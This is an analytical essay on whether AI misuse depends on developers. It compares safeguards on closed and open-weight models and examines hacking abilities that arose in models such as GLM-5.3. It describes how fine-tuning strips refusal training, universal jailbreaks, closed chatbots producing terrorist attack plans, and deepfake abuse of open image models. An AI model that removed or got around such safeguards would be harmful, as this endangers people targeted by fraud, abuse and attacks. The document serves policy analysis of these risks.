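# Does AI misuse depend on what developers provide? Open-weight models and the removal of safeguards

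## What a developer controls before and after releasing a model

General-purpose AI models are programs that respond to requests in ordinary language with text, images, code or sequences of actions on a computer. Most users mean no harm, but some use the models for scams, blackmail or breaking into computer networks, and governments worry that a few may get help with biological or chemical weapons. People disagree about how much such misuse depends on the developer's choices, and much of the disagreement concerns where the model runs. A *closed model* runs on machines its developer controls, and users reach it only through an interface such as a website or an app. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and modify.

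People who download a model get a file of numbers called *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of simple processing units, with each weight setting the strength of a connection between two units. Training adjusts the weights, which number in the billions, or trillions in the largest models, to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model with suitable hardware and freely available software.

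### How a developer makes a model

Developers first collect a vast number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and junk, and may also remove material they consider dangerous. In *pretraining*, they run this text through the model piece by piece and adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which is a large part of why a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The resulting *base model* has a good deal of knowledge about chemistry, law and programming, but it tends to continue text rather than answer questions, and it does not reliably refuse requests of any kind.

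*Post-training* turns the base model into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on examples of the work it should do. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to the better attempts, as judged by human ratings or, for mathematics and code, by an automatic check. Post-training can improve a model a lot. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the older Kimi K3 with far more post-training, across hundreds of kinds of task.

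A developer can also limit a model's abilities by choosing what it trains on. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro, so it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's figures from an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included and 33.3% for the older K3. Removing the material lowered the score, but this control looks weak here because the released model still did far better than K3.

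*Refusal training* uses the same tools to teach the model to decline harmful requests. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it also declines similar requests that were not among the examples. This does not erase what the model learned in pretraining. The refusals are stored in the same file of weights as everything else, so someone with the file can train or edit them away.

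The remaining safeguards are outside the weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a *model*, such as GPT-5, from a *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Within the system, an input filter can block a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can block an answer before it reaches the user. Monitoring can reveal a suspicious pattern across requests that look innocent individually, such as four hundred requests from one account in an afternoon for friendly emails about unpaid invoices, each in the name of a different bank. The developer can then close the account. If the model has a serious flaw, the developer can change it or withdraw it for everybody at once.

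None of these safeguards is fully reliable. Bengio and colleagues find that developers have made models harder to trick, but that attempts to get around the safeguards still succeed at a high rate.

### Capability and compliance

Suppose an airline sets up a chatbot on its website to discuss only flights. A customer asks it for a lasagne recipe, and it refuses, although the large model behind it could write a good one. The customer then asks a tiny model on an old phone, which immediately gives a recipe that leaves out the pasta. Neither model gives the customer a usable recipe, because the first refuses and the second isn't capable of writing one.

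The same distinction applies to more serious requests. *Harmful capability* is what a model is able to do that could serve serious harm, whether or not it refuses to do it. *Compliance* is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. ("Refuses" describes a pattern in the output, whether or not the model has intentions.) Misuse requires both, as well as a person who wants the harm.

Safeguards differ in whether they affect a model's capability or its compliance. Removing dangerous material from the training data lowers capability. Refusal training lowers compliance but leaves most of the capability intact. Filters and account bans change neither, but they limit what users can get from the model.

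A model's willingness to answer harmful requests doesn't show how much it could help with them. It may comply with 95% of such requests and give useless answers to all of them. Refusals can also hide dangerous knowledge, so a model that refuses everything may score close to zero on a test of material it knows fully. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to do more testing than developers of closed ones, on the assumption that somebody will remove the refusals after release.

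### Which controls remain under each form of access

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access that developers can give to a model, from models no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are freely available to everyone. Comparing three of these levels shows most of the differences that matter for misuse.

| Control | Closed model | Closed model that customers may fine-tune | Downloadable weights |
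|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Developer decides | Developer decides; customers add examples | Developer decides until release; anyone can train further |
| Refusal training | Stays in the model | Customers' training can weaken it; developer can test the result | Anyone with the file can remove it |
| Input and output filters | Yes | Yes | Only if the person running the model installs them |
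| Monitoring | Yes | Yes, including the customers' training examples | No |
| Account bans | Yes | Yes | No account to close |
| Repair or withdrawal | Reaches all users | Reaches all users | Affects new downloads only |

*Fine-tuning*, in the middle column, is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. When a company sells it as a service, the customer uploads the examples and the company runs the training and keeps the new weights on its own machines. This gives the customer some influence over what the model refuses, which opens a route to misuse that an ordinary closed model does not have. But the developer can still read the examples, test the altered model before anyone uses it, and cut off the customer's access.

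With downloadable weights, nearly everything below the first two rows depends on whoever runs the copy, which is often another company. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services among the places that offer Meta's newest open-weight model. A person who rents the model on such a service still has an account, and the cloud company can choose to filter, monitor and ban. An offender who wants to avoid these controls needs a private copy and the hardware to run it. This is a real obstacle for the largest models. The newsletter Understanding AI called Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from November 2025, difficult to run locally. But the obstacle is getting smaller. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises an 816-billion-parameter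 model that runs on Apple desktop computers.

After release, a developer also keeps some formal control through the licence. Open-weight models usually come with one, and some licences forbid harmful uses. For example, Paul (2026), in *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model*, explains that users may run, modify and redistribute Ergo free of charge, even in commercial products, as long as they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. A company with a legal department will probably take that policy seriously. But Amazon cannot observe what happens on a stranger's computer, and someone planning a fraud has already accepted larger legal risks than a breach of licence.

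### Why a release cannot be reversed

Once people have downloaded a model, their copies will keep working even if the developer and hosts such as Hugging Face, the best-known public library of models, delete theirs. Bengio and colleagues judge that deletion still puts a significant barrier in front of casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. But motivated ones can find a version that somebody has saved or uploaded elsewhere.

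A released model file keeps no connection to the company that made it. Understanding AI quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert's remark that "model weights alone cannot reveal anything to their creators". Lambert was discussing the many companies that cannot use Chinese open models because of where the models come from, even on their own machines and even when the people building the system know that the weights reveal nothing. Because the weights send nothing back, a developer who wants to know about misuse can't learn about it from the copies either.

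When the developer of a closed model fixes a flaw, every user gets the fixed version with their next request. An open-weight developer can publish a better version and recommend it, but cannot make anyone switch. Products that other companies have built on the old version keep its weaknesses.

So an open-weight developer has to make its decisions before release. It can give outside auditors full access first, or let progressively larger groups use the model before releasing it to everyone. It can also decide separately for each model whether to release the weights. According to Chen, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and found that it met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, closed.

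Weights can also get out without the developer releasing them. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have everything in the right-hand column of the table, and probably a stronger model than any that is free to download. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could keep out the most capable attackers.

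### What open weights are good for, and who publishes them

An open-weight release contains the trained parameters and usually some code for running them. A fully open-source release also includes the training code and data, and does not restrict use. Many models that people call "open source", including Meta's earlier Llama models, are only open-weight.

Privacy is the clearest benefit of open weights. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' notes or clients' papers to another company. Red Hat (2026), a software company, points to "air-gapped" installations, meaning computers with no connection to outside networks, which cannot use a closed model on a remote server. The same privacy prevents the developer from monitoring for misuse, because it cannot see requests made on other people's machines, whether they come from a hospital or a fraudster.

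Developers can fine-tune an open-weight model for a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues think this matters most for poorer regions, which could otherwise be shut out. Researchers can also examine the weights directly for flaws without asking permission, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find one.

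Open models also give users independence from a supplier. The user of a closed model depends on a company that can raise the price, change the model or stop offering it. In *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026), the chief executive of the American start-up Reflection AI says, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open." Reflection has an open-weight model to promote, but customers seem to share this view. Amazon (2026) says it opened Ergo partly because customers want control over their own AI.

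As of December 2026, many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that K3.1 Pro was available on Hugging Face. The model has nearly three trillion parameters and, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), came within three points of the leading closed model on one independent index. The other main Chinese developers are DeepSeek (V4.1-Flash), Alibaba (the Qwen family), Z.ai (GLM 5.3) and MiniMax.

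American companies published several large models in the autumn. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and Reflection released Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, a day later. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that neither matched the top Chinese models on a common test of computer tasks. Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and was released on 1 December, comes closer to them. Amazon compared eight open-weight models, leaving out DeepSeek and Qwen. K3.1 Pro scored best on eight of the nine public tests, and Ergo led on the ninth and on all three of Amazon's internal tests. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and Google the smaller Gemma models, and OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. The main European developer is Mistral, in Paris, whose current model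 is Mistral Large 4.

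## The claim that misuse depends on developers, and its critics

People who hold that AI misuse depends on developers may be making any of three claims:

- *The dependence claim*: nobody can misuse a model that no one has built and released.
- *The purpose claim*: a model has harmful abilities only where its developer put them in deliberately.
- *The prevention claim*: developers could prevent misuse if they chose to.

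The dependence claim is almost true by definition. The other two claims need their own evidence, though it is easy to assume they follow from the first. A developer's responsibility depends greatly on which claims hold.

### What would show each claim to be wrong

A person needs access to a model to misuse it, and models exist only because somebody trains them. Theft doesn't fit the claim's wording, since a thief could misuse a model that its developer never released, but even a stolen model had a developer. An offender who trained a model from scratch would be a developer too. The claim is testable only in a stronger version, that offenders rely on models other people made. Fraud gangs or terrorist groups would refute that version by training capable models of their own, though this would be expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank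 CSIS, instead describes extremists as opportunists who will exploit AI as it becomes part of everyday software.

The claim that misuse depends on developers implies little about responsibility. The developer is necessary for the misuse, but so are the chipmaker and the electricity company. The claim is also about developers as a group. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An offender may therefore need some developer but no particular one. This is the basis of the argument that someone else will release the model anyway.

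The purpose claim requires that abilities appear only where a developer aims the training at them, and that nobody else can add them later. A single ability that the developer didn't aim for would refute it. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro comes close to providing an example. It was far better than its predecessor at exploiting software flaws, even though Moonshot had cut material about cyberattacks from its training. The company was presumably aiming for better programming and got a good deal of hacking ability as well. Outsiders can also add abilities to a model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that after Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, users trained versions of it further on pornographic images.

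The purpose claim is false, so it is not generally fair to compare the developer of a dangerous model to someone who built a weapon. The developer may still have been careless about an ability that nobody intended.

The prevention claim is worth arguing about only if it means that a developer can offer a model for ordinary use and still stop its misuse. A developer can also prevent all misuse of its model by never building it, but that only restates the dependence claim. Stopping misuse of an available model takes safeguards that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, that offenders can't get around, and that keep working after release. Other developers need such safeguards too, since terrorists who are refused by one model could "shop around for another one", as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of developers' safeguards, puts it.

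Misuse of models whose developers had seriously tried to prevent it would count against the claim. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). All four are closed models, so their developers could have used any kind of safeguard. A defender of the claim can reply that the companies didn't try hard enough, and this may be right about some of them. But if every failure counts as a lack of effort, no evidence could refute the claim, so somebody has to decide beforehand what a serious effort would look like.

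According to the forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, many companies that develop open models have included few significant guardrails, and users can fine-tune away the ones that do exist. Developers who leave guardrails out choose to do so, while those who include them are unable to make them last but still choose to release the weights.

If the prevention claim were fully true, every case of misuse would be a failing by a developer. The weaker claim that developers can make misuse rarer or harder supports a weaker duty to take effective measures that don't impose an unreasonable burden.

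Phishing emails, which lure people to a malicious page or attachment, show how the dependence claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a company trains a model to write persuasive business emails, and a fraudster uses it to write one that warns of an urgent deadline and includes a link. The fraudster could not have misused the model if nobody had built it, but the company never trained it for fraud. The company also could not have stopped this use by improving the model's refusals. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property*, phishing emails are just regular emails. The malicious content is on the linked page, which was not part of the request, so the model could reliably refuse phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

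### The case for stressing developers' choices

Few people who emphasise developers' choices need the full prevention claim. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, and his co-authors make a more limited argument in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work out what could have led to it. Here the failure is a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and the authors examine how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. They end with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

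Casper explained the thinking in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* An attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, which are among the thresholds used in some laws on advanced AI. Casper thinks a very large attack of this kind will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

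This prediction treats closed models case by case but open-weight models as a single class, whatever refusals their developers trained into them, because people can remove those refusals by fine-tuning. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports finding about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that had been fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. An attack with help from a well-guarded closed model would count against the prediction, but after an attack, any closed model that helped will look poorly guarded. The prediction can be tested fairly only if someone grades the safeguards before an attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* makes a start on this by estimating the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak" for each model, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests.

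Image generators provide more direct evidence about developers' choices, because two companies released comparable models four months apart and made very different decisions. Kamachee and colleagues describe both releases. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a closed model. It filtered sexual content out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the finished images, required users to register, and suspended suspicious accounts. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 that August with open weights, after training it on lightly filtered internet data that contained pornography and child abuse material. Its safeguards were a licence, a user agreement, some testing before release, and a filter for explicit images that anyone who downloaded the model could switch off.

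Researchers later got some explicit images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Versions of Stable Diffusion, by contrast, became effective tools for making such images.

This is good evidence that the decisions mattered, but it can't show which mattered most, because Stability AI differed from OpenAI on all three of training data, filters and the release of the weights. The comparison also can't show what would have happened if Stability AI had been more cautious, since the people who misused Stable Diffusion had little reason to work around DALL-E 2's restrictions. Other people also contributed to the misuse. It mostly targeted celebrities at first, but software they released in the following months made it easy to depict private individuals.

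Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm" if they train a realistic video model without filtering out sexual content, add no adequate safeguards afterwards, and then publish the weights. They concede that no defence is perfect, but argue that obstacles still reduce harm because many would-be abusers give up when something becomes inconvenient. They also give a practical reason to concentrate on developers and the websites that distribute models, which is that there are far fewer of them than there are people downstream who modify or use the models. This reason would hold even if the developers were blameless.

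On terrorism, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes capability from compliance to argue for judging models by their guardrails. A model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and within that limit its compliance matters most. Developers can test and improve guardrails between releases, so it seems fair to judge them on the result. This argument suits closed models best, because a good result at an open-weight model's release applies only to the unmodified version. The Center itself asks whether developers should release a dangerously capable model at all without robust guardrails.

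### Looking beyond the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of this effort is misplaced. They argue, using the phishing email as an example, that models lack the context to identify misuse. Whether a text does harm usually depends on how someone uses it, and an offender can leave the intended use out of the request. The model can then only help with all such requests or refuse them all. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading part afterwards.

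Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. Their essay at first also listed sexual images of adults made without their consent, but they corrected it after a reader objected that a model can't determine whether the person consented. A model can only refuse all nudes, which many developers accept because they lose far less than they would by refusing all emails. I think this correction improves the argument, because it implies that refusals make sense wherever a developer can block a whole category without losing much. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, takes roughly this position. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

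The point about missing context was stronger in 2024 than it is now. A chatbot that writes one email can't see the page the email links to. But an AI agent might gather details about the victim, write the email, take over the account and copy the data, which would give the model context for nearly the whole crime. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves listed almost the same steps as a future ability that testers should watch for. With a closed model, this context gives the developer's safeguards much more evidence of misuse. It helps less with an open-weight model, because a user can remove the refusals however much context the model has.

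If refusals can't prevent most misuse, other defences have to. Narayanan and Kapoor want them where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing emails regardless of who or what wrote them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar tradition in engineering. Engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, which the paper calls "downstream" safety. Work on large language models is mostly "upstream", meaning that researchers study what a model could do before anyone has decided where it will be used.

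This is the thinking behind proposals to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Regulating use works well for a hospital or a carmaker, which can say what its system is for and answer for the result. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because a fraudster won't disclose the intended use. Enforcement then falls to the police, or to third parties such as email providers, who have to deal with a problem they didn't create. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this. Realistic fake images, for instance, force everyone to be more suspicious of photographs.

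They also want people to judge each release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools allow. In 2024 they reported that the marginal risk of open models was substantial for sexual images made without consent and low for automated discovery of software flaws.

The result for software flaws now needs checking against much stronger models. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats the warnings about open-weight hacking as a falsifiable prediction. Anthropic warned in April 2026 that the spread of abilities like those of its Claude Mythos model could have severe consequences. Lambert thinks Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 has reached that level, but found little public evidence of much change more than a month after its release. A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert largely kept to the original,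 calmer view, but admitted to being nervous about it and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what is coming. One reason for that view is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. This also makes the prediction slow to test, since harm may come long after the release that made it possible.

### Whether restricting release misses the real weakness

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models but denies that restricting downloads is the remedy. Gomes cites 2024 experiments in which Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of two models. One was Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, and the other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they altered through the fine-tuning service OpenAI sold to customers. On this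 view, the real weakness is that fine-tuning can undo safety training, and a ban on publishing weights would not fix that.

This is only half right. Safety training has the same weakness in open-weight and closed models, but the opportunities to exploit it differ, because a company that keeps its weights closed and sells fine-tuning can notice when a customer attacks the safety training.

Gomes's other main argument is that people who lose access to a model and get no supervised alternative may move to foreign providers, smuggled chips or private machines, where nobody is monitoring them. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both cases show people evading restrictions, but neither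 concerns withheld model weights, and office workers who use a forbidden chatbot are a poor guide to what a terrorist would do. Displaced users also need an alternative to move to, and if no comparable open-weight model exists, some of them will have to use a worse one.

Restriction does have a drawback that Gomes documents better. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI uses. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Downloading a model is one of the few ways most governments can get AI that they can run and adapt themselves. Someone could accept every safety argument for restriction and still think this loss outweighs the benefits.

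Gomes would rather build the controls into the chips, and proposes three rules to start with. Chips would have to keep a signed record of large training runs, the most capable models would run only on approved machines so that nobody could copy them freely, and the hardware would have to contact an authority periodically. Gomes concedes that older chips without these features would stay in use for years.

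Gomes criticises European rules because removing safeguards takes too little computing power to reach their thresholds. The proposed record of training runs has a similar problem, because its own threshold would have to be extremely low to catch a small fine-tuning job. The rule against copying would catch more, but a model tied to approved machines is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. The plan would therefore still restrict distribution of the strongest models.

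### Intent, foresight and control

Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can misuse. Hardly anyone blames a computer maker for a fraud committed on one of its laptops. The maker didn't intend the fraud, could foresee only that some buyers would be criminals, and had no control over the laptop after selling it. An AI developer can have some of these excuses without the others.

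| Who | Intended the misuse? | Could foresee it? | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a laptop | No | Only in general terms | Very little |
| OpenAI, with DALL-E 2 | No | Yes, and filtered for it | Could block requests and suspend users |
| Stability AI, with Stable Diffusion 1.0 | No sign of it | Probably, since OpenAI had already filtered for it | A licence |
| Someone who trains a version to make fake nudes of real people | Yes | Yes | None over other people's copies |
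| A website that hosts that version | Not necessarily | Yes, if the purpose is plain | Can delete its own copy |

Intent distinguishes the person who builds a tool for abuse from nearly everyone else in the table. It is of little use in assessing the large developers, so most of the argument about them is about foresight.

A company that publishes a video model today can know more than that some users will be criminals, because the history of image generators shows which abuse to expect and how quickly it can follow. Kamachee and colleagues can therefore call the harm foreseeable without accusing anyone of wanting it. Harm can also be foreseeable to a developer who never checked for it. This matters because, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, a company that tests its model thoroughly may have to admit that it is knowingly releasing something people can use for hacking. If only actual knowledge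 counted, developers would have a reason not to test. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore have outsiders probe models for misuse.

In terms of developer control, the comparison with a laptop suits open-weight models much better than closed ones. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests and cut a user off, which a laptop maker can't. An open-weight developer relies on a licence, which may have little effect. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence terms prohibited this.

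It would be odd, though, if a company could escape responsibility by publishing the weights and so giving up control, since it had full control when it decided to publish. Because it can't repair or recall the copies afterwards, its responsibility depends more on what it could have foreseen then.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest another ground for responsibility that doesn't require intent, foresight or control. Developers profit from the good uses of AI, so they should bear some of the burden of the bad ones. This argument applies more clearly to a company that charges for access than to one that gives its weights away, though a company that gives away something so expensive to make usually hopes to gain from it somehow.

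## Where harmful abilities come from

Some harmful abilities exist because somebody trained a model to have them, though this is not true as a general rule. What the developer could have done differently depends on whether the ability was trained deliberately, arose as a by-product of general training, or was added by an outsider. A developer that trained for an ability could have left that training out, while one whose model gained it as a by-product might have had to make the model less useful to avoid it.

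### Hacking as a by-product of programming

Developers don't choose each thing a model learns in pretraining. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), describes the general training of an earlier model in the company's GLM family. Z.ai trained the base model on 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), prioritizing code and reasoning early on. A collection of that size almost certainly includes bug reports, lectures on computer security, and programmers' arguments about what caused an error.

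Programming and hacking also require much of the same knowledge. Suppose a program sets aside space for twenty characters of a customer's name but never checks the length of what the customer types. A programmer who notices this can add a check, while an attacker can enter a much longer name and crash the program, or sometimes do something worse. Both have to read the code and work out how it would handle an input its author hadn't thought of. Turning the flaw into a working attack, called an *exploit*, takes further steps, but these are mostly programming too. The attacker writes code, runs it, finds out why it failed and tries again.

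Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. It attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and said the improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

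The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out indirect training, because ordinary programming exercises can include a good deal of security repair. But Anthropic's later products fit the account. Baptista and Chen of Reuters explain that Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, is a version of the company's Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards. So Anthropic didn't need to train a separate model specialised in hacking.

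Moonshot's experiment with K3.1 Pro gives a rough idea of how much harmful ability can arise as a by-product of other training. On the company's test of exploiting software flaws, the version trained with cyberattack material beat the older K3 by about 57 percentage points, and the released version, trained without that material, beat it by about 48. On this test, more than four fifths of the gain came from training that was supposed to be about other things. The true share may be smaller, since Moonshot's selection could have missed some security material. All three versions also started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining.

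### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, is a harder case because the company trained it for general programming and security work at the same time. It has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the documentation that accompanies the weights. This makes it easier to study where the abilities came from, because it rules out a larger model or further pretraining as the explanation.

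The starting model, GLM-5.2, was already strong. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, roughly level with a closed Anthropic model from February 2026.

SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) describes how Z.ai post-trained the model. Z.ai gave it complex coding tasks, some of which took days, in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) set up to resemble a software developer's workstation. Z.ai needed more sandboxes than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them, using real software projects as patterns. Another agent checked that each exercise had a solution before GLM-5.3 attempted it.

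*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one of the exercises. The model worked in a machine learning engineer's environment and had to find out why a training process had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output was no worse. An automated grader scored the attempt, and Z.ai accepted the score only if the grader also passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished one. The scores then guided the reinforcement learning.

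A model that gets better at that exercise also gets better at reading unfamiliar code, testing guesses about it, and continuing for hours after the first few guesses fail. These skills are all useful for building an exploit, even though nothing in the exercise concerns security.

### What the cybersecurity tests measured

Z.ai published scores on three cybersecurity tests for both versions. The last column gives the scores of Anthropic's restricted model for comparison.

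| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Produce an input that triggers a known flaw in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym | Develop working attacks within two hours / six hours (869 tasks) | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible towards full control, starting from 41 flaws in a browser component | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |

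CyberGym tests whether a model can write an input that triggers a software flaw somebody has already found. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, points out that news reports aren't quite right when they describe it, as they usually do, as a test of finding vulnerabilities. The test has 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. Results depend heavily on how much information the model is given about the flaw. The older model GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most.

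Triggering a flaw is also far from having something an attacker could use. In a separate search for new flaws, the CyberGym researchers found 759 crashes. People then reviewed the crashes and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

ExploitGym's tasks cover ordinary applications, the core of the Linux operating system, and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many tasks as GLM-5.2 under either time limit, but only about 15% of the tasks even with six hours.

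ExploitBench divides the path from a crash to full control into 16 steps, grouped into five tiers by how much damage each would allow, and scores a model by how many steps it reaches. A model can also reach a step through a different flaw from the one the task intended. According to noze, the share of steps that used the intended flaw ranged from 36.4% to 83.1%, depending on the model. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, though it presumably wouldn't matter to an attacker which flaw worked.

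### What Z.ai intended

Accounts differ on whether Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to hack. Z.ai titled its launch post "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", and the model card says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Both suggest that nobody planned the ability. KrASIA, a business news site, reports that Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model, and that the abilities appeared as the company expanded its reinforcement learning into longer and more varied programming work. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to get better at finding vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

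These accounts are compatible. A company can give a general programming model some security practice without making it a dedicated security model. Z.ai's surprise at how fast an ability developed also implies that it expected some development. DeepLearning.AI's article reconciles the accounts by explaining that Z.ai deliberately added data and environments that rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that this skill improved as intended, but the model's ability to build exploits improved more than the company had planned.

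Z.ai's actions on launch day also suggest that it had been aiming for vulnerability research. It opened a public register of software flaws, which had 2,436 entries within a few days, and announced a programme to scan open-source projects for bugs. SiliconANGLE credits GLM-5.3 with finding all the flaws in the register, but noze found that outside security firms and university laboratories had submitted most of them, and that one firm had submitted 56%. Z.ai probably wouldn't have had all these partners ready without planning for such work.

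Z.ai meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them improved more than Z.ai intended. It is less clear whether Z.ai rewarded any exploitation. DeepLearning.AI's article attributes the jump to the model "pursuing available rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities", which would mean that some of the training tasks rewarded attacks and that only the size of the improvement was unplanned.

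The scores are weaker evidence of a surprise than they appear to be. GLM-5.3 gained seven points on CyberGym, which tests the ability Z.ai had trained for, and thirty on ExploitBench, which tests one it hadn't. But GLM-5.2 already solved 77% of CyberGym's tasks, so GLM-5.3 could gain at most 23 points there. It failed on about a third fewer of those tasks than GLM-5.2 did, which is a substantial improvement.

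A comparison with Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that the security practice made GLM-5.3 better at building exploits than its general programming ability would explain. The two models scored about the same on DeepSWE, a software engineering test (67.5 for Kimi K3 and 66.9 for GLM-5.3), and tied on a broad index of useful tasks by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But GLM-5.3 completed 105 ExploitGym tasks in two hours and scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 completed only 36 and scored 32.2%. American and British government testers had also found in July that Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks.

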